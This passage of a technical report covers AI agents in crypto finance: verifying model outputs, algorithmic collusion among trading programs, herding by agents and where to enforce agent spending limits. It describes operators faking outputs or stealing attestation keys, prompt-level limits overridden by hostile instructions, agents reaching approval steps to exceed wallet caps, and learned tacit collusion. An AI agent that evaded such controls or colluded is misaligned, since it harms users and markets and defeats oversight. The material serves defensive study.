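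The service might take the agent's payment and return an error, an old price or a false one, and the receipt proves only that the agent paid. These payments are signed messages, like permits, so a spending limit that checks only the agent's transactions would miss them. Version 2 of the protocol offers a better place to check spending because, according to x402's website, it lets developers run their own code before and after each payment.

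Large payment companies now support the protocol. The x402 Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, formally began operating in July 2026 with backers including Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe (Dautner, *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project*, 2026). The payments company Block joined in September (PYMNTS, *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments*, 2026). On 10 November the foundation announced that PayPal had joined its governing board, which oversees budgets and marketing (EconoTimes, *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation*). Membership does not show how much these companies use the protocol.

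Estimates of use vary widely. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) cites a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis of about 138.5 million x402 transactions on Base by the end of September 2026. That is around 320 times the 432,913 payments that Shen and colleagues counted on the same network. The two counts probably cover different periods or define a payment differently. A transaction count is also a poor measure of demand, because one program can make thousands of tiny payments, including to a service its own operator runs. Allen and colleagues see promise in the low fees but argue that the crypto industry still has to show, with figures, that it offers agents any advantage over conventional payment systems.

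## Proving which model ran and on what input

When the loan contract receives the number 2 in answer to request 41, it repays $20,000. The signature on the answer shows which oracle node sent it, but not that the node ran the model the contract's author chose, or any model at all. A user whose agent has a wallet faces the same problem, since a signature on a transaction shows only which key signed it.

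*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a company that sells access to a model can save money without its customers noticing. It can run a smaller model, store the model's numbers less precisely, use a cheaper hidden prompt or return an old answer to a similar question. An oracle operator with money on the outcome could type the answer by hand instead of running the model.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim that needs proof as:

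y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the output, W is the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), x is the input, and r is the random seed that determines which words the model picks. The seed matters because an operator who can choose it can try different seeds until the model gives the answer they want. If the model answers "repay" only 10% of the time, trying 22 seeds gives a 1 − 0.9²² = 90% chance of getting that answer at least once. Sable therefore makes the seed depend on a number that the client supplies.

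The proof methods below rely on a commitment to the model's weights, usually a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the data, and nobody can find different data with the same hash. The contract stores the hash before the first request, so the operator cannot switch models later without detection.

### Attestation by the processor

The kind of hardware that Town Crier uses to fetch web pages can also run a model. For request 41, a trusted execution environment (TEE) could work as follows:

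1. The processor loads the program into the TEE and computes a hash of its code and settings, called the measurement.
2. The program checks the weights against the published fingerprint and runs the model on the input.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and a hash of the request number, the input and the answer. A certificate from the manufacturer vouches for the signing key.
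4. The contract checks the signature and the certificate, compares the measurement with the expected one, and confirms that the report belongs to request 41.

The measurement identifies a program but does not show what the program does, so someone has to read its code. For example, if the program accepts any prompt from the operator, changing the prompt does not change the measurement, so the report must also include a hash of the prompt.

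Allen and colleagues call the method highly efficient. In benchmarks on graphics processors, running language models in a TEE typically slowed them by less than 7%, so hardware can run almost any model in a TEE that it can run without one. Companies already sell such services. Tinfoil (2026), for example, claims that its product Modelwrap guarantees customers a specific set of weights. But only some AI processors support attestation, and Song notes that Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do not.

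In 2025, university researchers published several physical attacks on TEEs made by Intel and AMD. They placed a cheap device between the processor and its memory chips to observe or manipulate the encrypted data passing through it. Some of the attacks recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an operator could write "2" by hand, sign a report for a program that never ran, and pass all the contract's checks.

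Other attacks use only software. A hostile operating system may exploit a flaw in the processor or infer secrets from how a program uses memory. Manufacturers can often fix these flaws with an update, but the contract must then reject reports from processors without it. The physical attacks are harder to prevent because they exploit how the processor encrypts its memory, and Intel and AMD do not promise protection against them.

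That exception is serious here because the operator usually has physical access to the machine and is also who the contract needs protection from. Allen and colleagues consider TEEs suitable only where the parties can make some assumptions about the operator. Renting the machine from a large cloud company would help, but the contract would then depend on that company.

### Answers backed by a bond

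Optimistic verification applies UMA's system of bonds and challenges to a computation. During the challenge period, anyone can run the same model on the same input and dispute the operator's answer if their result differs.

Suppose that an operator gains G dollars from a false answer, and that someone detects it with probability d, in which case the operator pays a penalty P. If the operator keeps the gain even when caught, the expected profit is G − dP. Cheating does not pay when:

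dP > G

An operator who also liquidates loans might report "wait" when the model's output was "repay", then earn $9,000 from the liquidation. To deter this, the penalty has to exceed $30,000 if the chance of detection is 30%, and $180,000, as much as the entire debt, if the chance is 5%. A liquidation is hard to reverse, but if the contract could take back the gain, the earlier formula for UMA would apply, and a penalty above $21,000 would be enough at 30%.

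The false "wait" also causes harm during the challenge period, because it leaves the loan unprotected. A correct "repay" would be useless if the contract couldn't act on it for a day. The method is better suited to a prediction market, whose traders can wait for their money.

The chance of detection depends on whether checking is profitable. If rerunning the model costs $0.10 and a successful challenger earns $2, checking is profitable only when more than 5% of the answers are false. If the operator is honest, checkers have no reason to continue, and once they leave, the operator can cheat without being caught. The contract's users can avoid this by paying someone to check a random share of the answers. Checkers also need the weights, the full input and the seed, and Song points out that customers of a closed model never have all of these.

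When two parties disagree, the contract cannot run the whole model to find out who is right. Allen and colleagues describe a search that narrows the dispute to one step. Each party records a fingerprint of the program's memory after every step and commits to the whole record. The contract then compares their fingerprints from the midpoint. If these match, the disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Repeating this comparison on the disputed half narrows a billion steps to one in about 30 rounds, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. The contract then runs that step itself.

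Arbitrum and Optimism use this search for ordinary transactions. For a language model, updating the fingerprint after every memory change would be too slow. A newer system, Verde, divides the work into larger pieces, but the referee must then be able to carry out a large matrix multiplication, which a contract cannot do.

### When honest results differ

The search works only if two honest parties always get the same result. A shared seed removes the randomness in the model's choice of words, but not the differences caused by rounding. For example, if a computer keeps four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because it rounds 1,000.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001.

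Graphics processors (GPUs) add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware and software. A different order can slightly change the rounded result, which can change which word the model outputs when "repay" and "wait" are almost equally likely. That word then becomes part of the input for every later word. An honest operator could therefore lose a bond because a checker used a different processor.

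Verde fixes the order of the additions so that different machines get identical results. Another system, TAO, lets each machine use its normal order and accepts results within a range set in advance for each operation. This avoids penalising honest operators for rounding differences, but it could also let a dishonest operator make a small deliberate change. If the model scores "wait" only slightly above another action, that change might be enough to alter the decision.

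*TOPLOC* compares compact fingerprints of a model's internal values rather than its output text. The fingerprints take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the developers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision without false alarms, even across different types of GPU. Whoever checks the fingerprints still needs the model's weights.

### Proving an answer without running the model again

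With a cryptographic proof, nobody has to rerun the model. The operator runs it, commits to all the intermediate results, and proves that each follows from the earlier ones. The contract checks the proof against the input, the answer and the fingerprint of the weights. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, so the developer can keep the weights secret.

Checking can be much cheaper than computing. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the operator claims that A × B = C, where:

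A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

(A semicolon separates the rows.) The checker picks two random numbers, say v = (1, 10), and computes:

B × v = (65, 87)

A × (65, 87) = (239, 543)

C × v = (239, 543)

The last two results agree. If the operator had changed the 50 to 51, C × v would have been (239, 553). Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices the standard way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million.

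The operator must commit to C before learning v, because otherwise it could choose errors that cancel out. Software therefore computes v from a hash of the commitments. Solberg's system uses a more elaborate method called sumcheck, which also lets the checker avoid reading the matrices.

These proofs work with whole numbers, so developers first convert the model to integer arithmetic. That removes the rounding disputes but slightly changes the model. Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers in W). The integer version's top-ranked next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 83.2% to 81.8%.

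Song objects that companies normally serve the original version of a model rather than the integer version, so an honest company may be unable to prove that its model produced an answer when the two versions' answers differ. A company can avoid this by serving the integer version to everyone. Solberg found that the integer version generated text as fast as a common 8-bit version for one user, but only 79% as fast for 32 users at once.

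### From 18 million parameters to 400 billion

In early 2023, around when *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby et al., 2023) appeared, a proof for an 18-million-parameter model took about a minute. A later system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would therefore take 18 days.

The 18-day estimate is far too high, even for the older system. It multiplies 803 seconds by 2,000, as if every token needed a separate proof. Solberg lists 803 seconds as the time for 2,048 tokens, and once a reply exists, the model can process the whole text in a single pass.

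Two new systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic developed FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, as reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg, who works at the company MoonMath.ai, developed Sable. The figures are the developers' own:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
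| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters, all used for each token |
| Time to prove | 223 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for one text of 4,096 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
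| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Proving with FlashProve takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Solberg reports a factor of 41 to 50 for Sable, but his baseline is his own engine. The factor is about 90 against a faster standard engine, so the two systems have similar overhead. A 4,096-token proof with Sable costs 6.4 cents.

According to Solberg, a Sable proof covers every generated token, while a FlashProve proof by default covers only the token that follows a given text. If the model reasons before giving a one-token answer such as "2", the operator could write its own reasoning that leads to "2" and then prove that the model would continue that text with "2". FlashProve has an optional setting that checks the whole reply, but by a looser standard.

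Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve does not cover random sampling and that the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. Help Net Security adds that Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the code all match. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that Anthropic and other laboratories have no current plans to deploy the system. A contract that relies on a commercial model therefore cannot yet require such a proof.

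Proving time depends heavily on software and hardware, so smaller models are not always faster to prove. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports a proving time of 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters, with only 16 tokens of text. That test used 32 processor threads and no GPU.

Proof size is another obstacle on a blockchain. Ethereum charges at least 16 gas for each non-zero byte of data in a transaction, so a 19 MB proof would need roughly 300 million gas. That is as much as 14,000 plain transfers use, and far more than the limit for one transaction. *NanoZK* (2026) produces proofs of under 4 KB, but each covers only part of one layer of a small model.

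A developer can also shrink a large proof by producing a second, shorter proof that the first one is valid. Solberg has built only part of this step. Until it works, a committee of oracle nodes could check the large proof and report the result, but the contract would then have to trust the committee.

### Checking a sample of the computation

Some methods save time by checking only part of the computation. In one, the operator commits to every intermediate value, and the checker follows a random path from the output back to the input. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested this on Llama-2-7B. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12.4 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model. Allen and colleagues consider the method strong against an operator who runs a different model, but not yet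 against one who invents the intermediate values.

Song's system checks random samples of the computation and of the generated tokens. If a share s of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random samples all miss it is:

(1 − s)ᵏ

If 10% of the work is wrong and 20 samples are checked, the chance of missing every error is 12%. More samples reduce that chance, but Song's default settings only guarantee detection when at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. This may be enough to catch a company that saves money by using a cheaper model. It is poorly suited to payments, where one token can matter more than all the others. If an agent writes 500 tokens of reasoning and then an amount, an operator who changes one digit has altered about 0.2% of the reply.

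### Choosing a method

| | TEE | Optimistic verification | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | Typically under 7% | Little without a dispute, apart from the bond and the checks | Roughly 40 to 95 times the cost of running the model |
| Delay | Almost none | Hours or days | Minutes |
| Whom or what to trust | The manufacturer, and anyone with physical access | At least one checker with the weights and a reason to object | The cryptography and the code that checks the proof |
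| Largest practical model | Any that fits on supported hardware | Any that outside checkers can run | 32 billion parameters, or 400 billion if the model uses few of them per token |

A proof costs 6.4 cents, which is tiny compared with the loan's $180,000 debt. It takes 92.5 seconds, which is short compared with the roughly 16 minutes needed for finality but spans almost eight Ethereum blocks, and a liquidator needs only one block to act. Of the three methods, only a TEE can support a decision within seconds.

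The contract could also combine the methods by acting at once on an answer from a TEE and requiring a zero-knowledge proof within the hour. The operator would post a bond and lose it if the proof did not arrive. The repayment could not be undone, but an operator who used a stolen attestation key to cheat would lose the bond.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can show that a model ran correctly on the input it received, even if that input was false. If a model had received Moonwell's false cbETH price of $1.12, its operator could have proved that the model processed that price correctly. Song lists false data from outside tools among the things the system does not protect against. A proof doesn't protect against hostile instructions either, because a model that obeys a line on a web page has still run correctly on its input.

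An operator who chooses the input can also cheat by running the model on several sets of news articles and submitting only the run that gives the answer they want. The contract can prevent some of this by fixing the question, the data sources and the time of the search in advance, and by requiring proof that the search followed those rules.

The operator of an agent that holds a wallet could prove that the model answered "wait" and still use the wallet's key to send the $20,000 elsewhere. The proof constrains the payment only if the account's contract requires it before paying, or if the key never leaves a TEE that signs what the model decided.

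A model can also run correctly but have a bad objective, such as a reward that leaves out liquidation losses, or produce poor decisions. Kota's three models each answered the same 114 questions wrongly, and with a suitable proof system, an operator could have attached a valid proof to each of those 342 answers.

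## How agents affect one another in the same market

An operator can prove that an agent ran the right model, but the agent's earnings also depend on what other agents in the market do. Agents may learn not to compete with one another, or they may all make the same mistake at the same time. An agent with a predictable strategy may lose money to others who anticipate its trades.

### Earning more by trading less

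Suppose that most people value an asset at $100, two traders know it is worth $112, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. Both pay the final price:

| First trader buys | Second trader buys | Price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | $108 | $16 | $16 |
| 3 | 3 | $106 | $18 | $18 |
| 4 | 3 | $107 | $20 | $15 |

If each trader thinks only of the current trade, both buy 4. They would earn more by buying 3 each, but then either could gain by going back to 4 while the other stayed at 3. People who form a cartel usually talk to each other to prevent such defections.

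*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether trading programs can get the same result without communicating. In each period of the simulated market, two programs know the true value of a new asset. A noise trader buys or sells at random, and another group of investors responds only to the price. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders from the programs and the noise trader. Neither program sees what the other bought.

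The programs use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. Here the situation consists of the last period's price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

The researchers set α, the weight of new experience, to 0.01 and the discount factor γ to 0.95. The programs traded at random at first, then increasingly chose the action with the highest estimated value. Each experiment had 1,000 separate runs, and a run counted as finished only when no program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

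With π for a program's average profit, the researchers measured the result as:

Δ = (π − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

When there was little random trading, Δ was about 0.75, and the programs earned about 10% more than they would have in competition. In the table, a Δ of 0.75 would mean $17.50 each instead of $16.

### Punishment and bad luck

The programs kept their profits high in this quiet market by punishing each other. Dou and colleagues showed this by using an unexpected order to move the price after training. The programs did not react to a small change. After a larger one, both traded aggressively in the next period and somewhat aggressively in the one after.

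In the table, a trader who buys 4 while the other buys 3 gains an extra $2. If both then buy 4 for two periods, that trader loses 2 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.95² = $3.71, so cheating loses money overall. When the researchers removed the last period's price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the punishments sustained it.

Punishment cannot work when random trades dominate the price, because a program cannot tell whether its competitor caused a change. The programs still earned more than the competitive profit, for a reason the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Suppose that buying 4 units earns $16 on average, buying 3 earns $15, and a burst of random buying causes a loss of $1,000 on the larger purchase. Ignoring future profits, the estimate for buying 4 falls to:

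0.99 × 16 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = $5.84

The program now usually buys 3, so it rarely tries 4 again and its estimate for 4 stays too low. A lucky gain of $1,000 would raise the estimate to $25.84, but the program would then keep buying 4 and the estimate would drift back towards $16. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. This effect is strongest for large purchases because they are more exposed to random price changes, and both programs end up trading cautiously. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively for a period, the other did not react.

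The programs' extra profit comes from other people in the market. In the quiet market, each program earned about 54 in the model's units, while the investors who responded only to the price lost about 108. Prices also contained less information about the asset's value. Limiting the programs' memory might prevent punishment, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could make the learning error worse.

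Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that people cannot collude without an agreement. This is a reasonable objection to the word "collusion", particularly for the noisy market, where the programs make the same mistake without enforcing anything. However, the losses are the same whatever the behaviour is called. Dou and colleagues note that existing antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, so it would largely miss this behaviour.

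### From the simulation to a blockchain

The simulation's results would apply to a public blockchain only if several of its conditions held there. The most doubtful is that only a few traders have the valuable information. In the simulation, the programs' extra profit generally shrank as the number of programs rose from two to nine. Anyone can open an account on a public blockchain, so high profits should attract competitors, unless they lack the data or speed to compete.

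Training time is another obstacle. The simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per Ethereum block, 20 million periods would take 7.6 years. Traders would have to train their programs in simulations, and the learned behaviour would have to hold up against competitors trained elsewhere. Training may be getting faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* describes work by Frick in which a newer learning method reached prices above the competitive level with much less training than Q-learning. Frick studied sellers setting prices, a simpler problem than trading on private information.

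A blockchain could also make punishment easier. The simulated programs had to infer each other's trades from the price, but every trade in a liquidity pool is public. A program that recognises a competitor's account could respond to that competitor directly, although the competitor can open a new account at any time.

Dou and colleagues did not test language models, which, unlike the programs they tested, do not keep a table of estimates and usually do not learn from their trades while in use. But a language model might reach the same outcome by reasoning that aggressive trading will provoke a response, or by reading a note in its memory about a large loss. Removing past prices from the model's input, as the researchers did with their programs, would help show whether punishment was involved.

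All the simulated traders used the same algorithm with the same settings. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues say this similarity helps both kinds of collusion but isn't necessary. They add that trading systems built on similar foundation models could become alike. Many agents already rely on the same few language models, so similarity is an easier condition to meet than the others.

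### One mistake, many trades

Agents that think alike can also cause trouble without profiting from it. Suppose that 1,000 agents each hold 0.5 ETH, and that each has a 2% chance of misreading a news report and selling. If their errors are independent, about 20 agents sell, and the number almost never exceeds 50. If they all run the same model on the same prompt and the same report, nearly all of them may misread it at once. In the extreme case, all 1,000 sell 2% of the time and none sell otherwise, which still averages 20 sales.

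The difference matters because each sale lowers the price for the next seller. In a pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, ignoring fees, the results are:

| Agents that sell | ETH sold | Price afterwards | Average price received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | $1,961 | $1,980 |
| 1,000 | 500 | $889 | $1,333 |

When one agent sells and the price in a trading pool falls, other agents may read the drop as bad news and sell too. If a lending contract uses the pool's price, these sales can also trigger liquidations.

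*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a well-designed market can work efficiently even when individual traders are naive, but that the argument for this assumes that traders' errors are independent. Such a market may work poorly when many traders make the same mistake.

Some evidence from real trading comes from DX Terminal Pro, the event in which every agent used the same model and prompt template. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 agents then active (45%) bought the same token, FEET, within an hour. Barton and colleagues report that the agents did not communicate but read the same market data, and each purchase increased the trading volume and momentum that the next agents saw.

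About 300,000 transactions in 21 days is an average of 595 an hour across all tokens. Purchases of FEET alone were at least 2.6 times that in this hour, so the hour was exceptional even if trading was generally busier early in the event.

Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 sell cascades, which they define as at least ten agents selling the same token within ten minutes. The largest involved 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between agents. Some of the cascades in the total may not reflect herding. Across 12 tokens, the event's transactions average about eight per token every ten minutes. If half were sales, a popular token could easily have reached ten by chance.

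The researchers also found a sign of diversity, as 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the same token. They attribute this to differences in users' settings, strategies and existing holdings. But the figure does not show that buying and selling were balanced, because it would include a period with 437 sales and one purchase.

Barton and colleagues think the shared prompt, model and data probably made the rushes larger, but they do not claim to have isolated the cause. Human traders also rush into popular tokens, and people would have seen the same rising prices. The clearest example of a shared error is the misread compensation rule that led to the DOGPANTS sales.

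A useful experiment would give half the agents a different model while keeping the users' settings and market data the same. If rushes became smaller, the shared model would be part of the cause; if not, the shared data or prompt would be a more likely explanation. Using different models may not reduce rushes much, since the models that settled prediction-market questions often made the same errors. Spreading the agents' decisions over a longer period might help more, because later agents could see that the price had already moved, though they might also treat the move as a reason to join in.

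### Secret strategies and insiders

If many people use the same trading strategy, someone who can predict its trades can profit at their expense. *The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) studies collective investment algorithms, which invest for a group of users by a shared set of rules. These include automated investment advisers and AI-managed crypto funds. All seven crypto projects surveyed in the paper kept their strategies private.

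In their model, a strategy takes the state of the blockchain and returns a trade or a set of probabilities over possible trades. The strategy is private to the extent that the public's predictions differ from these probabilities. For each state, the researchers measure the difference as:

δ = ½ × the sum of |public's probability − true probability| over all possible trades

They then average δ over the states. If a fund is certain to buy ETH and outsiders consider buying and selling equally likely, δ is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If everyone can predict the purchase, δ is zero.

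The definition of fairness compares an insider who knows the fund's strategy with an ordinary trader who knows only public information. Each can trade immediately before and after the fund, over a number of rounds. The fund is unfair if the insider's profit exceeds the ordinary trader's by more than a chosen amount with more than a chosen probability.

Fábrega and colleagues prove that a fund can be unfair in this sense only if its strategy is at least partly private. If the public could predict the trades as well as the insider, an ordinary trader could do whatever the insider does and earn the same. A private strategy is unfair only if a trader can use the hidden information to make money, which is not always possible.

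Very little information may be enough. Suppose that a fund is about to buy ETH with 100,000 USDC or sell 50 ETH, and the public considers both equally likely. An employee tells a friend which it will be. The friend spends 50,000 USDC on ETH in a pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC just before the fund trades, and sells it just after:

| What the fund does | Friend's result before fees |
|---|---|
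| Buys ETH with 100,000 USDC | Gain of $4,932 |
| Sells 50 ETH | Loss of $4,703 |

Someone who guesses would gain $115 on average, less than the roughly $300 that a 0.3% pool fee would take. The friend needs only one bit, "buy" or "sell", to earn about $4,600 after fees whenever the fund buys. An employee could hide that bit in the time of a social media post, for example, so investors would struggle to detect the leak. Using Uniswap data from June 2024 to July 2025, Fábrega and colleagues found that even a minimal leak allowed an insider to extract significant value from a simulated private fund.

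### Public strategies and arbitrage

Publishing the fund's strategy removes the insider's advantage by giving everyone the same information, but it also lets other traders copy the fund. If the fund is about to buy a token at $10 because it expects the price to reach $15, they can buy first, which raises the price the fund pays. Copying is risky because the fund's prediction may be wrong. An attacker can avoid this risk by sandwiching the fund's trade, which means buying just before it and selling immediately after.

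A private fund can protect itself from sandwich attacks by sending its transactions through a private channel. This does not help a transparent fund, because an attacker can run the published strategy and predict the trade. The attacker does not need the code if it can query the strategy's output for any situation.

If the fund protects itself by setting a strict price limit, an attacker can make its order fail by buying first and pushing the price above the limit. Fábrega and colleagues model the conflict as a repeated ultimatum game, in which one side proposes how to divide a gain and both get nothing if the other refuses. They prove that an attacker can force the fund to leave room for arbitrage by threatening to keep invalidating its orders. If a trade would earn the fund $10,000 and the attacker demands $4,000, the fund gets $6,000 by accepting and nothing by refusing.

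This proof relies on a simplified market with one pool and a fund whose trades are fully predictable. A fund could make its trades less predictable by choosing partly at random, but this can be expensive. Suppose that the fund in the example decides at random whether to buy or wait. An attacker who buys first gains about $4,617 after fees if the fund buys and loses about $300 in fees if it waits. With a probability q that the fund buys, the attack is unprofitable on average when:

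4,617q < 300(1 − q), which means q < 0.061

The fund would have to skip about 94% of its good trades. A less drastic defence would be to buy at a random time within an hour, so that the attacker would have to hold ETH for longer and risk a fall in its price. But the fund might then buy after the expected price rise, and it would have to keep the chosen time secret until the trade was complete, for example inside a TEE.

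Fábrega and colleagues simulated a transparent fund and found that even moderate defences against arbitrage significantly reduced its profits. The simulated fund always predicted prices correctly, which makes its strategy more valuable to copy than a real fund's would be. A fund with no skill at prediction has little to lose from copying, but an attacker can still sandwich its trades.

Traditional finance lets managers keep their strategies secret and relies on investor-protection law to stop insiders from abusing that knowledge. Many crypto funds fall outside those rules, so their investors have to choose between trusting the people who know a secret strategy and accepting lower returns from a public one.

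Separate agents can create a similar problem if they all use a public template. DX Terminal Pro used an openly available model, and users' settings and strategies were public. Anyone who also obtained the prompt template could have estimated which tokens the agents would buy next. Randomness in the model's word choice would have made these predictions uncertain, and the 2.3% trading fee would have made most attacks unprofitable. The same agents would be a more attractive target on an exchange with a 0.3% fee.

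### Finding flaws in contracts

An agent can also try to make money by exploiting flaws in a badly written contract. Allen and colleagues report that many researchers have used AI to detect buggy or fraudulent contracts. These methods have traditionally relied on simple machine learning and worked best in controlled settings with plenty of training data. Current language-model agents can probably do more than this description suggests.

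Developers can use the same tools to find flaws before deployment. But a developer has to find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose that a contract has ten flaws and a tool finds each with a probability of 90%. The developer has a 0.9¹⁰ = 35% chance of finding them all. If an attacker's tool is equally good and its errors are independent, the chance that it finds at least one flaw the developer missed is:

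1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.9)¹⁰ = 61%

If the attacker's and defender's tools always miss the same flaws, the attacker won't find any that the defender missed. Their shared errors would protect the contract, but only until someone builds a better tool.

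## Limits, approvals and records that constrain an agent

A user can decide in advance how much an agent may spend, whom it may pay and when it must ask for approval. These limits can reduce losses from flawed contracts, hostile instructions and competing traders that the user did not foresee. For example, the user might let the loan agent spend up to $5,000 a day, and only on repaying the loan. How well this limit holds depends on which software enforces it.

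### Four places for a limit

A limit written only in the prompt is enforced only by the model, and a hostile instruction can cause the model to exceed it. The trade-size slider in DX Terminal Pro worked through the prompt, so it influenced how much the model spent but did not restrict it. Barton and colleagues also set a maximum trade size and a maximum slippage outside the model, and no trade that exceeded either could settle. The agents' role in the contract let them trade but not withdraw funds.

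A policy check is a program that tests each transaction against fixed rules before it is signed. It still enforces those rules even if an attacker fully controls the model's output, as long as the model cannot edit the rules or sign by another route. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, states that its guarantee is void if the agent can call the signing functions directly. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a wallet's spending cap did not hold when the agent could access the approval step.

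A smart-contract account can itself enforce a daily spending limit, such as $5,000. A thief who takes over the agent's server and copies its key still cannot exceed that limit. The owner's key can change the limit, so that key has to be kept somewhere the agent cannot reach.

The protocol that the agent calls also has limits. The lending contract blocks any new loan above 75% of the deposit. Its designers wrote that rule to protect the lenders, so it does not stop a compromised agent from borrowing up to the limit and sending the money to a stranger.

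| Where the limit is | Attacker controls the model | Attacker controls the agent's server | Attacker has the agent's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Policy check on the agent's server | Holds if the model cannot reach the key or the rules | Fails | Fails |
| Policy check on a separate machine that keeps the key | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Wallet contract | Holds | Holds | Holds |
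| Protocol | Holds, but mainly protects the protocol | The same | The same |

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing spending caps, time windows and approved recipients as close to the wallet as possible, and leaving questions of judgement to software outside the chain. For example, a wallet contract can check whether an amount exceeds $5,000, but not whether selling ETH is the last resort.

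Checks that involve judgement can also be easier to manipulate. *SoK: Security and Privacy of AI Agents for Blockchain* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) describes a check in ElizaOS that scores the risk of each proposed trade from the token's performance and market conditions, and blocks trades below a chosen trust score. Someone who pushes up the token's price may improve its score.

### Permitted calls and temporary keys

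The narrowest useful limit for the loan agent is a list of permitted contracts and functions. The list needs only two entries, one for letting the lending contract withdraw USDC and one for repaying the loan. It should also restrict the inputs. If the repayment function lets the caller name the borrower, for instance, the agent could use the user's money to repay a stranger's loan.

Some contracts also let an administrator replace their code without changing their address, so the list would still permit calls to a contract whose new code steals deposits.

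A temporary key, like the earlier one that can only repay the loan and expires on Friday, is often called a session key. Algithami notes that a short lifetime limits the loss even if the owner is slow to cancel the key. This benefit disappears if software on the agent's server can renew the key automatically.

### How much can leave before anyone notices

Suppose the wallet contract caps payments at $5,000 in any 24 hours, and the user takes 36 hours to notice a theft and cancel the agent's key. An attacker takes control at 11 p.m. on Monday and immediately sends out $5,000. The cap blocks further payments until 11 p.m. on Tuesday, when the attacker sends out another $5,000. The user cancels the key at 11 a.m. on Wednesday, so the total loss is $10,000.

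If the cap resets at midnight instead, the attacker can take $5,000 on Monday evening, $5,000 just after midnight and $5,000 early on Wednesday, or $15,000 in total. The attacker can take the first $10,000 within minutes. If the theft begins before noon, the 36 hours span only two calendar days and the loss is at most $10,000, but an attacker can wait until the afternoon to begin.

A cap that resets is simple to program because the contract only has to store a date and a total. A rolling cap needs a record of each recent payment. A compromise is an allowance that refills steadily, at $5,000 / 24 = $208 an hour, and never exceeds $5,000. Starting with a full allowance, the attacker can take at most:

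5,000 + 36 × 208.33 = $12,500

Faster detection lowers all three figures. If the user cancels the key within 20 hours, the rolling cap limits the loss to $5,000. A temporary key that expires after 12 hours has the same effect, even if nobody notices a problem.

These bounds assume that the cap counts every way for money to leave the account. A withdrawal permission moves no money when the agent grants it, so a simple cap doesn't count it. Whoever has the permission can later take the tokens without calling the wallet contract. The contract therefore has to count the permission as spending, or require the agent to cancel it by the end of the same transaction.

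A wallet also needs a token's price to enforce a cap in dollars. If the wallet had used Moonwell's false cbETH price of $1.12, a $5,000 cap would have let the agent send 4,464 cbETH.

### A permitted trade at a terrible price

Many trades are not payments, because the account gets another token in return. Suppose the wallet lets the agent sell ETH for USDC to reduce the debt and does not count these sales towards the cap. ETH trades at $2,400. A compromised agent sells 20 ETH, worth $48,000, to a small pool that holds 10 ETH and 24,000 USDC. It receives:

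24,000 × 20 / (10 + 20) = $16,000

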